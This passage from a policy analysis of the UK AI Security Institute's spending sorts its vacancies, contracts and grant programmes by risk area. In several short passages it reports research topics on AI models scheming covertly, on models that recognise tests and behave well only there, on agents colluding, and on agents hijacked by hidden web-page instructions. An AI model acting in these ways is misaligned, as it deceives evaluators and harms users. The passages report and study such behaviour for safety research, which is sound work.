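The critics have a better case about the general direction of policy. In July 2025, Feryal Clark told Parliament in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* that Kyle had also proposed a shift towards national security, defence and sovereignty for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Kyle pushed two research bodies in the same direction within months, so his priorities explain more of the shift towards security than the ease of measuring cyber risk does.

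These partnerships also complicate any count of staff. If a defence scientist spends a year on AISI's biological tests, the Ministry of Defence may well pay the salary. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage CBRN risks between them, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as harmful. AISI supplies them with research. Its own Chem Bio team covers chemistry and biology, and there is no public sign of a team for radiological or nuclear risks. AISI's headcount would therefore understate British government spending on CBRN risks. Societal resilience has no obvious equivalent of the defence laboratory, although the new AI Economics Institute will do some related work.

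### What the job advertisements reveal

On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board had eight entries. Four were vacancies, and the other four were expressions of interest, which let AISI collect names in case a post comes up. A job site had also reposted at least five AI Security Institute vacancies in May. Sorted by risk, they look like this:

| Category | May 2026, five vacancies | October 2026, four vacancies | October 2026, all eight entries |
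|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyber misuse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Societal resilience | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Systemic risk (UK sense) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General or other | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The single cyber entry is the hardest to classify. In the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, AISI says that the team evaluates models' capabilities in cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research. The entry counts as cyber misuse because cybersecurity comes first in the stated aim and most of the methods are cyber methods, such as attacks on realistic practice networks. But autonomy and AI research belong under alignment, and counting the entry there instead would give alignment four of the eight entries and cyber misuse none. The choice does not matter for spending yet, because an expression of interest costs nothing until AISI hires someone.

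Alignment leads in October on either count, and cyber misuse, the most easily measured of the five risks, had no vacancy in either month, which is not what the streetlight effect predicts. One of the alignment entries fits that prediction especially poorly. In an advertisement from early 2026, the AI Security Institute said it was building a team on the risks of AI agents because models of those risks were far less developed than the ones for cybersecurity and chemical-biological harm. In October it was advertising for a workstream lead with the same remit, so the team may still have been small.

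I would not put much weight on the table as a whole, however, because job advertisements reflect growth and turnover, not the number of people in post. A cyber team of thirty with no vacancies would not appear in it, while a new team of three that wants two more people would look like a priority. The senior engineering post in Chem Bio also appears in both months, and may be a single vacancy that AISI had failed to fill in five months.

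The posts also differ in size, so counting each as one overstates societal resilience's share of hiring. The Human Influence vacancy in May was a six-month contract at the lowest advertised grade, worth under £40,000 in salary, whereas both Chem Bio posts were senior and one was to lead a new engineering group. However, Built In's *AI Security Institute*, a job listing from June, includes another post for experiments on AI's effects on society, so AISI was hiring in that field more than once in the year.

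Secrecy affects Chem Bio most. By November 2026 AISI required everyone joining that team to pass Developed Vetting, an intensive security clearance. For the cyber team, it asked for a basic check and preferred people eligible for a middle level. The May vacancies in Chem Bio were open only to British nationals. Vetting and a small pool of applicants probably keep these advertisements up for longer, which would inflate the team's share of the vacancies listed at any one time. AISI also tells the public less about what the team does. The Star reported that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

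One of the May advertisements comes closest to giving a team size. In it, AISI described Chem Bio as a team of machine learning researchers and engineers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, policy specialists and generalists. These nine plural nouns would mean at least 18 people if nobody fitted two descriptions. But one person can be both a virologist and a biosecurity expert, and recruiters tend to make a team sound broad, so 18 is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

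Teams that serve several risks at once are a larger problem. Suppose an institute has 20 people on cyber misuse, 10 on societal resilience and 30 on safeguards and testing methods (these numbers are invented). If the shared 30 are counted under "general or other", cyber misuse has twice as many staff as societal resilience. But if 20 of those 30 spend their time on cyber tests and none spend time on societal resilience, the ratio is four to one.

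AISI's agenda gives some reason to expect such a tilt. The post-training group, which looks for ways to get the best performance from a model under test, concentrates on cyber attack, dual-use science and autonomous systems. The safeguards group, which tries to break the protections developers build into their models, works with the cyber and dual-use science teams. Counting both groups as general is right because nobody outside knows how they divide their time, but it probably understates the work on cyber misuse and CBRN.

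### Contracts and payments

Evidence about staff does not show what AISI buys from outside, for which risk or at what price. The place to look for its suppliers and prices is in government spending records. British departments publish notices of their larger contracts on the Find a Tender website, and every month they list payments above £25,000. The search has to cover two departments, because AISI's page on the government website now places it in the Cabinet Office, but payments from before the move in 2026 would be in DSIT's lists.

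AISI's research agenda gives some idea of what its contracts might cover. The institute runs experiments and surveys with members of the public, and it planned to compare how well unskilled people carry out cyber tasks with and without an AI model. It has also invited outsiders to find ways of hijacking AI agents. Each of these probably involves paying someone. Partnerships such as the one with the voice company ElevenLabs may involve no payment, in which case they would not appear among the contracts.

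Suppose a notice describes a two-year, £300,000 contract for a firm to recruit 500 people without scientific training, half of whom will use an AI model to plan laboratory work with a harmless virus. The contract would count as CBRN, at £150,000 a year, because its purpose is to learn whether AI helps a novice towards a biological weapon. If the notice's only description were "recruitment of participants for human studies", the contract could belong to Chem Bio, Criminal Misuse or Human Influence, so the whole sum would have to go under "general or other". A contract for cloud computing would nearly always go there too, however much of the computing one team used.

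A count of AISI's contracts by risk would tend to make societal research look better funded, relative to CBRN and cyber misuse, than it is. Departments can legally withhold contract notices to protect national security, and cautious officials can write vague ones. Both are more likely for a test of biological weapons knowledge than for a survey about chatbots.

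## Grant awards: the Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

Grants are the part of AISI's spending that outsiders can count project by project. AISI has published the title, leaders and host organisations of all 20 projects in its first programme, the Systemic Safety Grants. Most study harm to services, workplaces or public debate, or the behaviour of many AI systems together. None is about CBRN, and none is mainly about AI-assisted cyber attack. The second programme, the Challenge Fund, had £5 million to award, but there seems to be no public list of recipients.

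### From Seoul to 20 awards

Michelle Donelan, then the minister responsible, announced the Systemic Safety Grants at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and promised up to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), guidance published the same month, explains that AISI had so far concentrated on AI models themselves and on how people might misuse them or they might cause harm by accident. The government now wanted research on the systems and infrastructure in which the models operate. It planned to award about 20 exploratory grants first and to call for more substantial proposals later.

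Applications for the fast grants opened on 15 October 2024 and closed on 26 November, with the first awards due in February 2025. The UK government's launch announcement, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, put the first phase at £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000, with the rest of the £8.5 million to follow in further phases. Peter Kyle, by then science secretary, gave an economic argument for the programme. He wanted people to adopt AI faster and thought this depended on public trust. That is a reason to study AI in hospitals and workplaces, even if the possible harm there is much smaller than that of a pandemic.

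According to *Strengthening AI resilience*, the AI Security Institute's announcement of the winners, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. A panel of experts chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber security company NCC Group, then judged the 82 on merit and potential impact. The institute chose the final 20, which were about one in four of the shortlisted applications and at most one in 15 of all applications.

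Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the review for AISI. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, AISI would choose projects based on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives", so it could balance the portfolio as it liked. Without the 82 shortlisted titles, outsiders cannot tell how far the awards reflect AISI's preferences, the reviewers' preferences or what researchers happened to propose.

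According to the same document, the shortlisting might also involve partial randomisation, which usually means a funder draws lots among applications too close in quality to rank. AISI did not mention a draw in its later account of the selection.

### The 20 projects by risk

Five projects deal with particular sectors: finance, health, the courts, hazardous industry and vehicles. Three deal with work and public services, three with AI agents that interact, two with disinformation and two with privacy. One project each deals with agents that operate a computer, secure hosting of models, learning from incidents, and decision theory. The title of the remaining project, *BRA(AI)N: Building Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation*, doesn't mention a sector.

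The table sorts the projects by risk, based on their titles and AISI's short descriptions of its themes. Several projects might well belong in different categories if judged by their full proposals. The last column gives a second category for projects that fit it about as well as the first.

| First-named lead and host | Subject | Category | Could also be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babuta, Alan Turing Institute | AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Societal resilience | – |
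| Bronstein, Oxford | AI agents for judging whether information is reliable | Societal resilience | – |
| Sheil, Cambridge | Safety of AI in the public sector | Societal resilience | – |
| Bentley, King's College London | Skills of people who work with AI-run machinery | Societal resilience | – |
| Neff, Queen Mary | Workplace skills to counter AI risks | Societal resilience | Systemic risk (UK sense) |
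| Shuaib, Newton's Tree | Oversight of language models in clinics | Societal resilience | – |
| Keers, Ulster | AI agents in judicial decisions | Societal resilience | – |
| Thomson, Health and Safety Executive | AI in high-hazard environments | Societal resilience | – |
| Serb, Edinburgh | AI guidance for investment strategies | Societal resilience | Systemic risk (UK sense) |
| Liza, East Anglia | BRA(AI)N | Societal resilience | General or other |
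| Miceli-Barone, Edinburgh | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | Systemic risk (UK sense) | Alignment |
| Du, King's College London | Cooperation within systems of AI agents | Systemic risk (UK sense) | Alignment |
| Zaidi, Leeds | Cooperation among AI agents in telecoms | Systemic risk (UK sense) | – |
| Lu, Coventry | Synthetic data in the development of autonomous vehicles | Systemic risk (UK sense) | Societal resilience |
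| Macrae, Nottingham | Investigating and learning from AI incidents | Systemic risk (UK sense) | General or other |
| Bibi, Oxford | AI agents that use a computer's operating system | Alignment | Cyber misuse |
| Hawes, Oxford | How AI should make hard choices | Alignment | – |
| Kogias, Imperial | Confidential and secure running of AI models | General or other | – |
| McGill, Glasgow | AI in smart wearable devices | General or other | Societal resilience |
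| Ehsan, Southampton | AI that works out where someone took a photograph | General or other | Societal resilience |

Bibi's project could be classed as alignment or cyber misuse. It concerns agents that use a computer as a person would, by opening files and running programs. If the danger is that an agent deletes the wrong folder while trying to help, the project is about alignment. But an attacker could also hide instructions in a web page to make the agent attack its owner's machine, and research on that would be closer to cyber misuse. AISI lists the work under securing AI infrastructure, which slightly favours cyber misuse. The project's title begins with the safety of the agents, which favours alignment, and the table uses the title to class the project as alignment.

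Miceli-Barone's project at Edinburgh puts AI agents into games. AISI says it explores how competition or collusion might emerge without designers intending it. If the pricing agents of several shops learned to collude, they would harm customers across a whole market at once, which is systemic risk in the UK sense. But an agent that colludes against its designer's wishes is misaligned, and the project's title refers to "improving" the agents' behaviour, so it could also count as alignment. The same is true of Du's project. Moving both to alignment would cut systemic risk from five projects to three and raise alignment from two to four.

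The two privacy projects are hard to classify for another reason. They concern harm to individuals, such as a stranger learning someone's address from a photograph, rather than harm to institutions or public debate, so both go under "general or other". A broader definition of societal resilience would include them.

The full range for each category, if every doubtful project went against it or in its favour, looks like this:

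| Category | Projects | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber misuse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Societal resilience | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Systemic risk (UK sense) | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| General or other | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The distinction between societal resilience and systemic risk is the least certain in the table, so their combined total is more reliable than either count. Together they account for 15 of the 20 projects, and for at least 11 under any reasonable coding. With grants capped at £200,000, 15 projects would receive at most £3 million. AISI's announcement doesn't give the individual sums, but 20 grants at the cap would use exactly the £4 million set aside for the phase, so most awards were probably close to the cap.

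### Why there is no CBRN or cyber-attack project

Biosecurity and cyber defence projects were both eligible for the Systemic Safety Grants. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), a note for applicants from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), suggested AI tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA, spotting new pathogens early and detecting cyber attacks automatically. The press release for the launch named cyber attacks in its subheading, next to deepfakes. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explained that such projects would complement the institute's own tests, which measure whether a model can help with an attack, by examining how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to one.

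AISI invited work on the two risks that people most often accuse it of favouring, but funded no project that is clearly about either. This is evidence against the streetlight effect, though probably not strong. AISI already had its own teams on both risks and may have seen no need to fund outsiders. The result could also be chance. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten applications was about biosecurity or cyber attack. If AISI had chosen 20 winners at random, it would have chosen none of these about 12% of the time.

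A simpler explanation for the small number of alignment projects is that AISI ruled out research on models themselves. In its misinformation example, training a model to make fewer factual errors was out of scope, but helping people to trust legitimate content despite unreliable AI was in scope. AISI does not seem to have applied the rule very strictly. It says that Hawes and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, are exploring improvements to decision theory so that AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which sounds a lot like work on the systems themselves.

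Bias is also absent from the titles, although the note for applicants included questions about biased transport systems and emergency services that reinforce bias. Ministers excluded bias from the institute's work in February 2025, around the time the awards were due. A connection is possible, but 20 titles are too few to show one. A project on public services or the courts may also well examine bias without naming it in the title.

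AISI told applicants that the competition would extend its activities to systemic safety by drawing on outside experts. Because AISI intended the grants to fill gaps rather than mirror its own priorities, the programme's 75% share for societal and systemic research doesn't indicate the share inside AISI. The whole first phase equals about 6% of AISI's final budget for 2025/26, and the projects were to last roughly a year. University groups then have to find another funder, unlike a permanent team, which keeps its salaries.

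### The second phase

AISI designed the first phase partly to prepare for the second, and one of its main tests of success was whether the projects identified "promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2". No second call appears to have opened. In spring 2025 the AI Security Institute's grants page listed the application window as closed and described the programme's objectives in the past tense, without mentioning another phase.

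If there was no second phase, researchers received at most £4 million of the £8.5 million announced in Seoul, leaving at least £4.5 million (53%) unaccounted for. The budget documents do not show what happened to that money because AISI had no line of its own before April 2025.

The Challenge Fund is an obvious place for the missing money to have gone. It opened in March 2025 with £5 million, close to the missing sum, and had the same maximum grant. If ministers did turn the second phase into the new fund, societal and systemic research was crowded out in the absolute sense, because those fields would have received most of a second round of the old programme but were only one of the new fund's four priorities. However, the similarity of the two sums may be a coincidence, and no document connects them.

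The second phase may also have been delayed rather than cancelled. AISI expected to use the first projects' results to guide it, and those projects were due to finish around spring 2026. A few months later the government disbanded AISI's department, so a new grant competition would not have been a top priority that summer.

### What the projects have produced

The Alan Turing Institute's project on disinformation has the most visible results. In February 2026 the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security released a report on the same subject. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, the researchers argued that people use AI tools after terror attacks and similar events to spread conspiracy theories and incite violence, and that the government's crisis procedures cannot cope with the speed and scale of this activity.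 They called for clear protocols for how officials should respond. The grant probably paid for the report, judging by its subject and the people involved.

The centre's main count appears in the headline of Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. Sam Stockwell, one of the grant's three leaders, added a third finding in the security magazine Intersec (2026), that more people now get their news from chatbots, which have in some cases amplified misinformation after a crisis. His article begins with the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024, and he also sees ways AI could help the emergency response.

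The figure of 15 crises counts events during which AI-made or AI-spread falsehoods circulated. It does not measure how many people believed them or whether they led to more violence. To measure that, the researchers would have to compare similar crises with and without such material, and there are few similar crises. The project is still useful because the government can write a protocol for its press officers without knowing the exact effect.

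Results from the other 19 projects are harder to trace. AISI's terms required grant holders to make every reasonable effort to publish what they learned and to release any software under an open-source licence, so there should be more to find. Academic papers often appear a year or more after funding ends, so it is too early to treat a lack of published results as failure.

### The Challenge Fund

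The UK government launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after it renamed the institute. Its press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, said the £5 million programme reinforced the institute's "renewed security focus". Each grant was worth between £50,000 and £200,000, so the full £5 million would fund 25 to 100 projects.

UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priorities, taken from its guide: safeguards against misuse, control, alignment, and societal resilience, which includes protecting critical systems such as energy grids and financial markets. This report counts control as alignment, so that category had two of the four priorities. Safeguards usually count as "general or other", although a project to stop a model from giving advice about pathogens would count as CBRN.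 AISI also mentioned cyber attacks among the fields it might support and welcomed good ideas outside the four areas. The priorities are therefore only a rough guide to the awards.

The Challenge Fund also gave AISI's researchers more influence over the projects than the Systemic Safety Grants had, where outside reviewers did the first sift. Applicants to the fund sent AISI an expression of interest, and those who passed worked with an AISI "research sponsor" to revise the full proposal. This probably made the research more useful to the institute. It may also have directed more grants to the risks with the largest AISI teams, because a team of 20 can sponsor more proposals than a team of three. AISI has not described how it assigned sponsors.

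Under the Challenge Fund's original terms, the AI Security Institute (AISI) would pay grantees at the end of a project, once it had approved a final evaluation report. This suited large universities much better than small charities, and after complaints AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced the change three months after the launch, by which time more than a hundred applications had arrived. AISI also rewrote the fund's priority areas to match its new research agenda, which includes cyber misuse and dual-use science, so the revision may have made the fund more open to work on both.

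According to the press release, successful projects would be announced within 12 weeks, but AISI's page listed up to 12 weeks for the first stage, four to six for the full application and another 12 for the decision. The fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025, so even on the longer timetable, the last applicants should have had a decision by the end of February 2026.

### Coding without a list

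Those answers do not appear to be public. The fund's notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement site, gives a start date of 1 April 2026 but lists no winners. Officials last edited it in October 2025. A second notice, on the site from July 2025, lists no winners either. The official grant listing, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, explains the terms and who could apply but lists no awards. AISI may have kept the list private because some of the research is about defeating safeguards, it may have made few awards, or it may not have got round to publishing them.

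This leaves more money uncoded than coded. The table combines the £5 million with the £4 million of Systemic Safety Grants, using three different assumptions about how AISI divided the £5 million. It also assumes that each of the 20 earlier grants was worth £200,000 and that AISI spent both sums in full.

| If the Challenge Fund went | Alignment | Societal resilience and systemic risk (UK sense) | General or other |
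|---|---|---|---|
| Equally to its four priorities | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| Entirely to control and alignment | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Entirely to societal resilience | 4% | 89% | 7% |

The first row is probably closest to the truth, but the other two are possible, and the societal and systemic share ranges from a third to nearly nine-tenths across the three. The 75% figure for the Systemic Safety Grants is not a reliable measure of AISI's grants as a whole, because AISI set up that programme for societal and systemic research. The gap between these figures matters less when compared with AISI's later Alignment Project, which made single awards of up to £1 million.

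Departments list payments above £25,000, but a £200,000 grant paid in 12 equal monthly instalments comes to about £16,700 a month, below that threshold. The change to monthly payments helped small charities with their cash flow, but it may also have kept most of the fund out of the published lists.

Acknowledgements in papers could help identify the fund's awards, but a paper's subject is not enough to show who funded it. For example, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), by three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, fits the fund's interest in control. They searched more than 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations that users had posted on X and found 698 incidents in which a system appeared to scheme (to pursue a goal of its own covertly) or did something related. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between October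 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Other funders also pay for such work, so the subject alone does not justify listing the study as an alignment grant. A list of awards compiled from studies that match the fund's priorities would always show that AISI had followed them, whether or not it had.

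## Grant awards: the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is AISI's largest grant programme, and it funds only alignment research. At £27 million, it is three times the combined size of the Challenge Fund and the first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants. The money came from the UK government, two other governments, companies and charities, and AISI has not published the UK government's share.

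### From £15 million to £27 million

The government launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AISI's founding partners included:

- two British public funders, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA);
- the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity;
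- Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business;
- three private funders, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

The new fund was large for the field. It was worth about $20 million, while Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such research, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) But ARIA already had a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which is larger than AISI's three grant programmes combined, so counting only AISI's grants understates what the British state spends on alignment.

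In February 2026 the fund grew by £12 million. The new partners were OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government did not say who provided the other £6.4 million, some of which may have come from the founding partners.

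### How AISI chose the projects

Researchers had six weeks to apply. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners came from eight countries.

AISI's own researchers did most of the first sift, as they had for the Challenge Fund. They then spent about a month helping the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel assessed the revised proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the strength of the team. Actionability meant that a project needed tangible outputs. A research paper counted as an output, so a purely mathematical project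 could qualify, and the criterion did not necessarily favour risks that are easy to measure.

The guidance also allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so the awards would partly reflect the priorities of any company that did so. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI denied having any such influence and said its money paid for more of the projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, since full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant four months later. Anthropic and the other founding partners joined early enough to score proposals, but AISI has not said whether any of them did.

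One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, but it did not explain in its announcement of the winners how it did so in this case.

### The UK government's share

Only two contributions have public figures. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that Canada's federal government committed C$1 million (a little over £0.5 million) through CIFAR. It is also unknown whether the February increase included any British public money, and whether the £27 million includes up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from AWS. Both affect the maximum that the UK government could have paid.

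| Assumption about the £27m | Most the UK government can have paid |
|---|---|
| February increase may include UK money; AWS credits are extra | £20.9m |
| February increase may include UK money; total includes £5m of AWS credits | £15.9m |
| February increase came entirely from others; AWS credits are extra | £14.5m |
| February increase came entirely from others; total includes £5m of AWS credits | £9.5m |

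The true figure is probably lower than the one in whichever row applies, because the table assumes that Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the other founding partners gave nothing. The lower two rows are more likely to apply than the upper two, because AISI presented the extra money together with the new partners.

The known figures set almost no lower limit on the UK government's contribution. It certainly paid for some of the research, because *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026) names DSIT as the funder of the institute's project, but one grant could be as small as £50,000. AISI says it has more than £15 million in grant money. If that covers all three programmes, subtracting £9 million for the two older ones leaves about £6 million for alignment. But AISI may only be repeating the Alignment Project's launch figure, which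 included other funders' money.

Even £20.9 million would be a modest part of AISI's spending. Spread over two years, it would be about £10.5 million a year, or 17% of a £60 million budget, and some of it might come from UKRI or ARIA instead of AISI.

### Cash, credits and investment

The £27 million is probably not all cash. AISI offered support that could combine money for salaries, computing credits and advice from its researchers. Transformer described computing from AWS and Anthropic as part of the original £15 million. The government listed the AWS credits as one of three kinds of support but didn't say whether the total included them. If the total included the AWS credits, worth about £5 million, and the rest was money, the fund had about £22 million in cash. Microsoft may also have given credits, which would make the cash total lower.

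For-profit companies could also apply. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), universities and non-profits would typically receive grants, while companies might receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. Investors hope to get their money back with a profit, so counting these investments as grants would overstate the subsidy to alignment research. There is no public figure for how much of the fund was invested this way.

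It is also unclear how much of the £27 million the 60 projects received. In February 2026 AISI described the money as "available", and in March Narayan told Parliament that the consortium was distributing "up to £27m". By August, the fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, put first-round awards at over £27 million for "over 60" projects.

These statements can all be true if AISI made a few more awards after February and used up the fund. But AISI was planning another round in February, so it may have held some money back, and the later wording may be imprecise. The limits on individual grants do not show which explanation is right, because 60 awards of between £50,000 and £1 million could cost anything from £3 million to £60 million.

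### What alignment money buys

AISI published a list of the winners and said that their projects covered mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but its announcement does not give the number of projects in each field. The table shows ten projects that AISI, CIFAR or the host institutions have described.

| Lead and host | Subject | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann, Yale, and Morris, MIT | How incentives and information shape an AI system's behaviour | Economics |
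| Jin, Toronto | Guarantees against misbehaviour when several AI agents work together | Game theory |
| Duchi, Stanford | The data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Statistics |
| Kong, Alberta | Whether further training can reliably correct a model after release | Statistics |
| Jiang, Alberta | Estimating the rate of very rare failures | Statistics |
| Van Roy, Stanford | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Mathematics |
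| Kahn, Toronto | Simulated physics data for testing theories of how AI learns | Physics |
| Silverstein and Ganguli, Stanford | A training method with more predictable results | Optimisation |
| LawZero | An AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them | Computer science |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Models that notice when they are in a test | Computer science |

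Statistics has three of the ten projects, economics and game theory have two, and cognitive science has none. These shares are a poor guide to the other 50 projects because AISI picked three of the ten to show the range of its awards, Canada paid for four, and the other three come from two institutions that publicised their success. For example, the two Stanford projects led by Duchi and Van Roy appear in the Stanford MS&E news item *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

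Two of the projects show what the money pays for in practice.

The Tübingen project studies a problem that could undermine most safety tests. An evaluator might give a model access to a fictional company's email to see whether it leaks a secret. The model may detect that the company looks fake and keep the secret for that reason. The evaluator would record a pass, even though the same model might leak a real company's secrets.

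The team plans to build benchmarks for this "test awareness" and develop methods for detecting and changing it inside a model. One way would be to train a small model to behave differently in tests, then look for the pattern of internal activity that appears only when it recognises a test. If suppressing that pattern makes the model behave in a test as it does in ordinary use, evaluators have a way to check whether a pass is genuine. The grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years.

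AISI's cyber and CBRN teams could also use the results, because a model could hide its skill at cyber attacks or biology when it recognises a test. The whole grant still counts as alignment under the coding rule, because its stated aim is to keep models from behaving differently after release.

Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta deals with failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in a million, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily. Yet an evaluator who tried 10,000 typical conversations would have only a 1% chance of seeing one. If none appeared, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 3,300, a limit some 300 times higher than the actual rate.

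Jiang will use statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where she is a fellow. One common tool is to test the riskiest cases much more often than they occur, then correct for the difference. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is of a risky type, and that the model fails in one in 1,000 of those and never in the rest. The overall failure rate is again one in a million, but 10,000 tests of the risky type would produce about ten failures. Dividing the observed rate by 1,000 gives the rate in ordinary use. However, evaluators have to know which conversations are risky and how common they are, so this method would not find a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

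Jiang's grant is C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists the same amount for each of the four Canadian projects, with a possible second year. Funding all four for two years would cost C$1.32 million, more than Canada has committed, so some may end after a year unless it adds money.

The streetlight effect does not explain these awards well. Both projects try to measure things that current tests miss, and *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the fund's organisers deliberately chose areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated. Still, most of the ten projects treat alignment as a mathematical or statistical problem. The fund accepted non-technical proposals, but none of the ten is mainly a study of law or government policy. The selection may therefore have favoured questions that researchers can state precisely,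 even if they cannot yet answer them.

### The three UK programmes compared

The headline figures for AISI's three grant programmes total £36 million, and the Alignment Project accounts for three-quarters of that. Its share is smaller if money from other funders is excluded.

| Sum counted for the Alignment Project | Systemic Safety Grants (£4m) | Challenge Fund (£5m) | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
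| £27m, the full fund | 11% | 14% | 75% |
| £21.4m, without OpenAI's money | 13% | 16% | 70% |
| £14.5m, launch money without Canada's | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| £9.5m, the same without AWS credits | 22% | 27% | 51% |

Removing OpenAI's grant makes little difference to alignment's 75% share. The UK government's contribution to the Alignment Project matters far more, and it is unknown. If it was less than £9 million, alignment received less than half of the public money in the three programmes. The known figures are consistent with this, so the 75% does not necessarily reflect the government's own preference.

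Sorting the money by risk instead of by programme raises alignment's share, because some of the older grants also went to alignment. If the Challenge Fund divided its money equally among its four priorities, alignment received about 83% of the £36 million, and societal resilience and systemic risk (in the UK sense) together received 12%.

The alignment awards were also larger on average. The AI Security Institute capped its systemic safety grants at £200,000, while the alignment awards averaged about £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million.

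| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Average award | At most £200,000 | About £450,000 |
| Funded, out of all applications | At most one in 15 | At most one in 13 |
| Funded, out of those shortlisted | 24% | 59% |

The Challenge Fund is missing from this table because AISI has not published its awards.

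Much of the difference in average size may come from the length of the projects. The systemic projects were to last about a year, whereas AISI recommended six to 24 months for alignment projects. Over two years, an average award of £450,000 would be £225,000 a year, slightly more than the maximum systemic grant. The average also includes any computing credits, and award sizes vary widely, with the Canadian awards a fifth of the average.

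The similar success rates suggest that both fields had far more applicants than the available money could support. They are not evidence of which field deserved more funding, because a fund that offers up to £1 million to researchers anywhere in the world will attract more applications, including more weak ones, than a fund with a £200,000 limit. AISI has also not published the scores of the proposals it rejected.

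The success rate for Alignment Project applications also depended on the money added later. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects at the average award size. Without that money, AISI would have funded 48 projects, or about one in 17 applications, a slightly lower success rate than in the systemic safety competition. With only the original £15 million, it would have funded about 33, or one in 24. The extra money probably also explains much of the high success rate among shortlisted applicants, because AISI drew up its shortlist before most of the new partners had publicly joined.

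The Alignment Project opened two days before the Challenge Fund closed, and AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to both older programmes to look for opportunities in the new one. This was useful advice for someone with a rejected proposal on control methods, but a researcher who wanted to study how hospitals cope with faulty AI would have had to refocus the project on misaligned systems.

### The second round

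In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both said that a second round would open that summer. AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave the same timing in March. By August, according to the fund's website, AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

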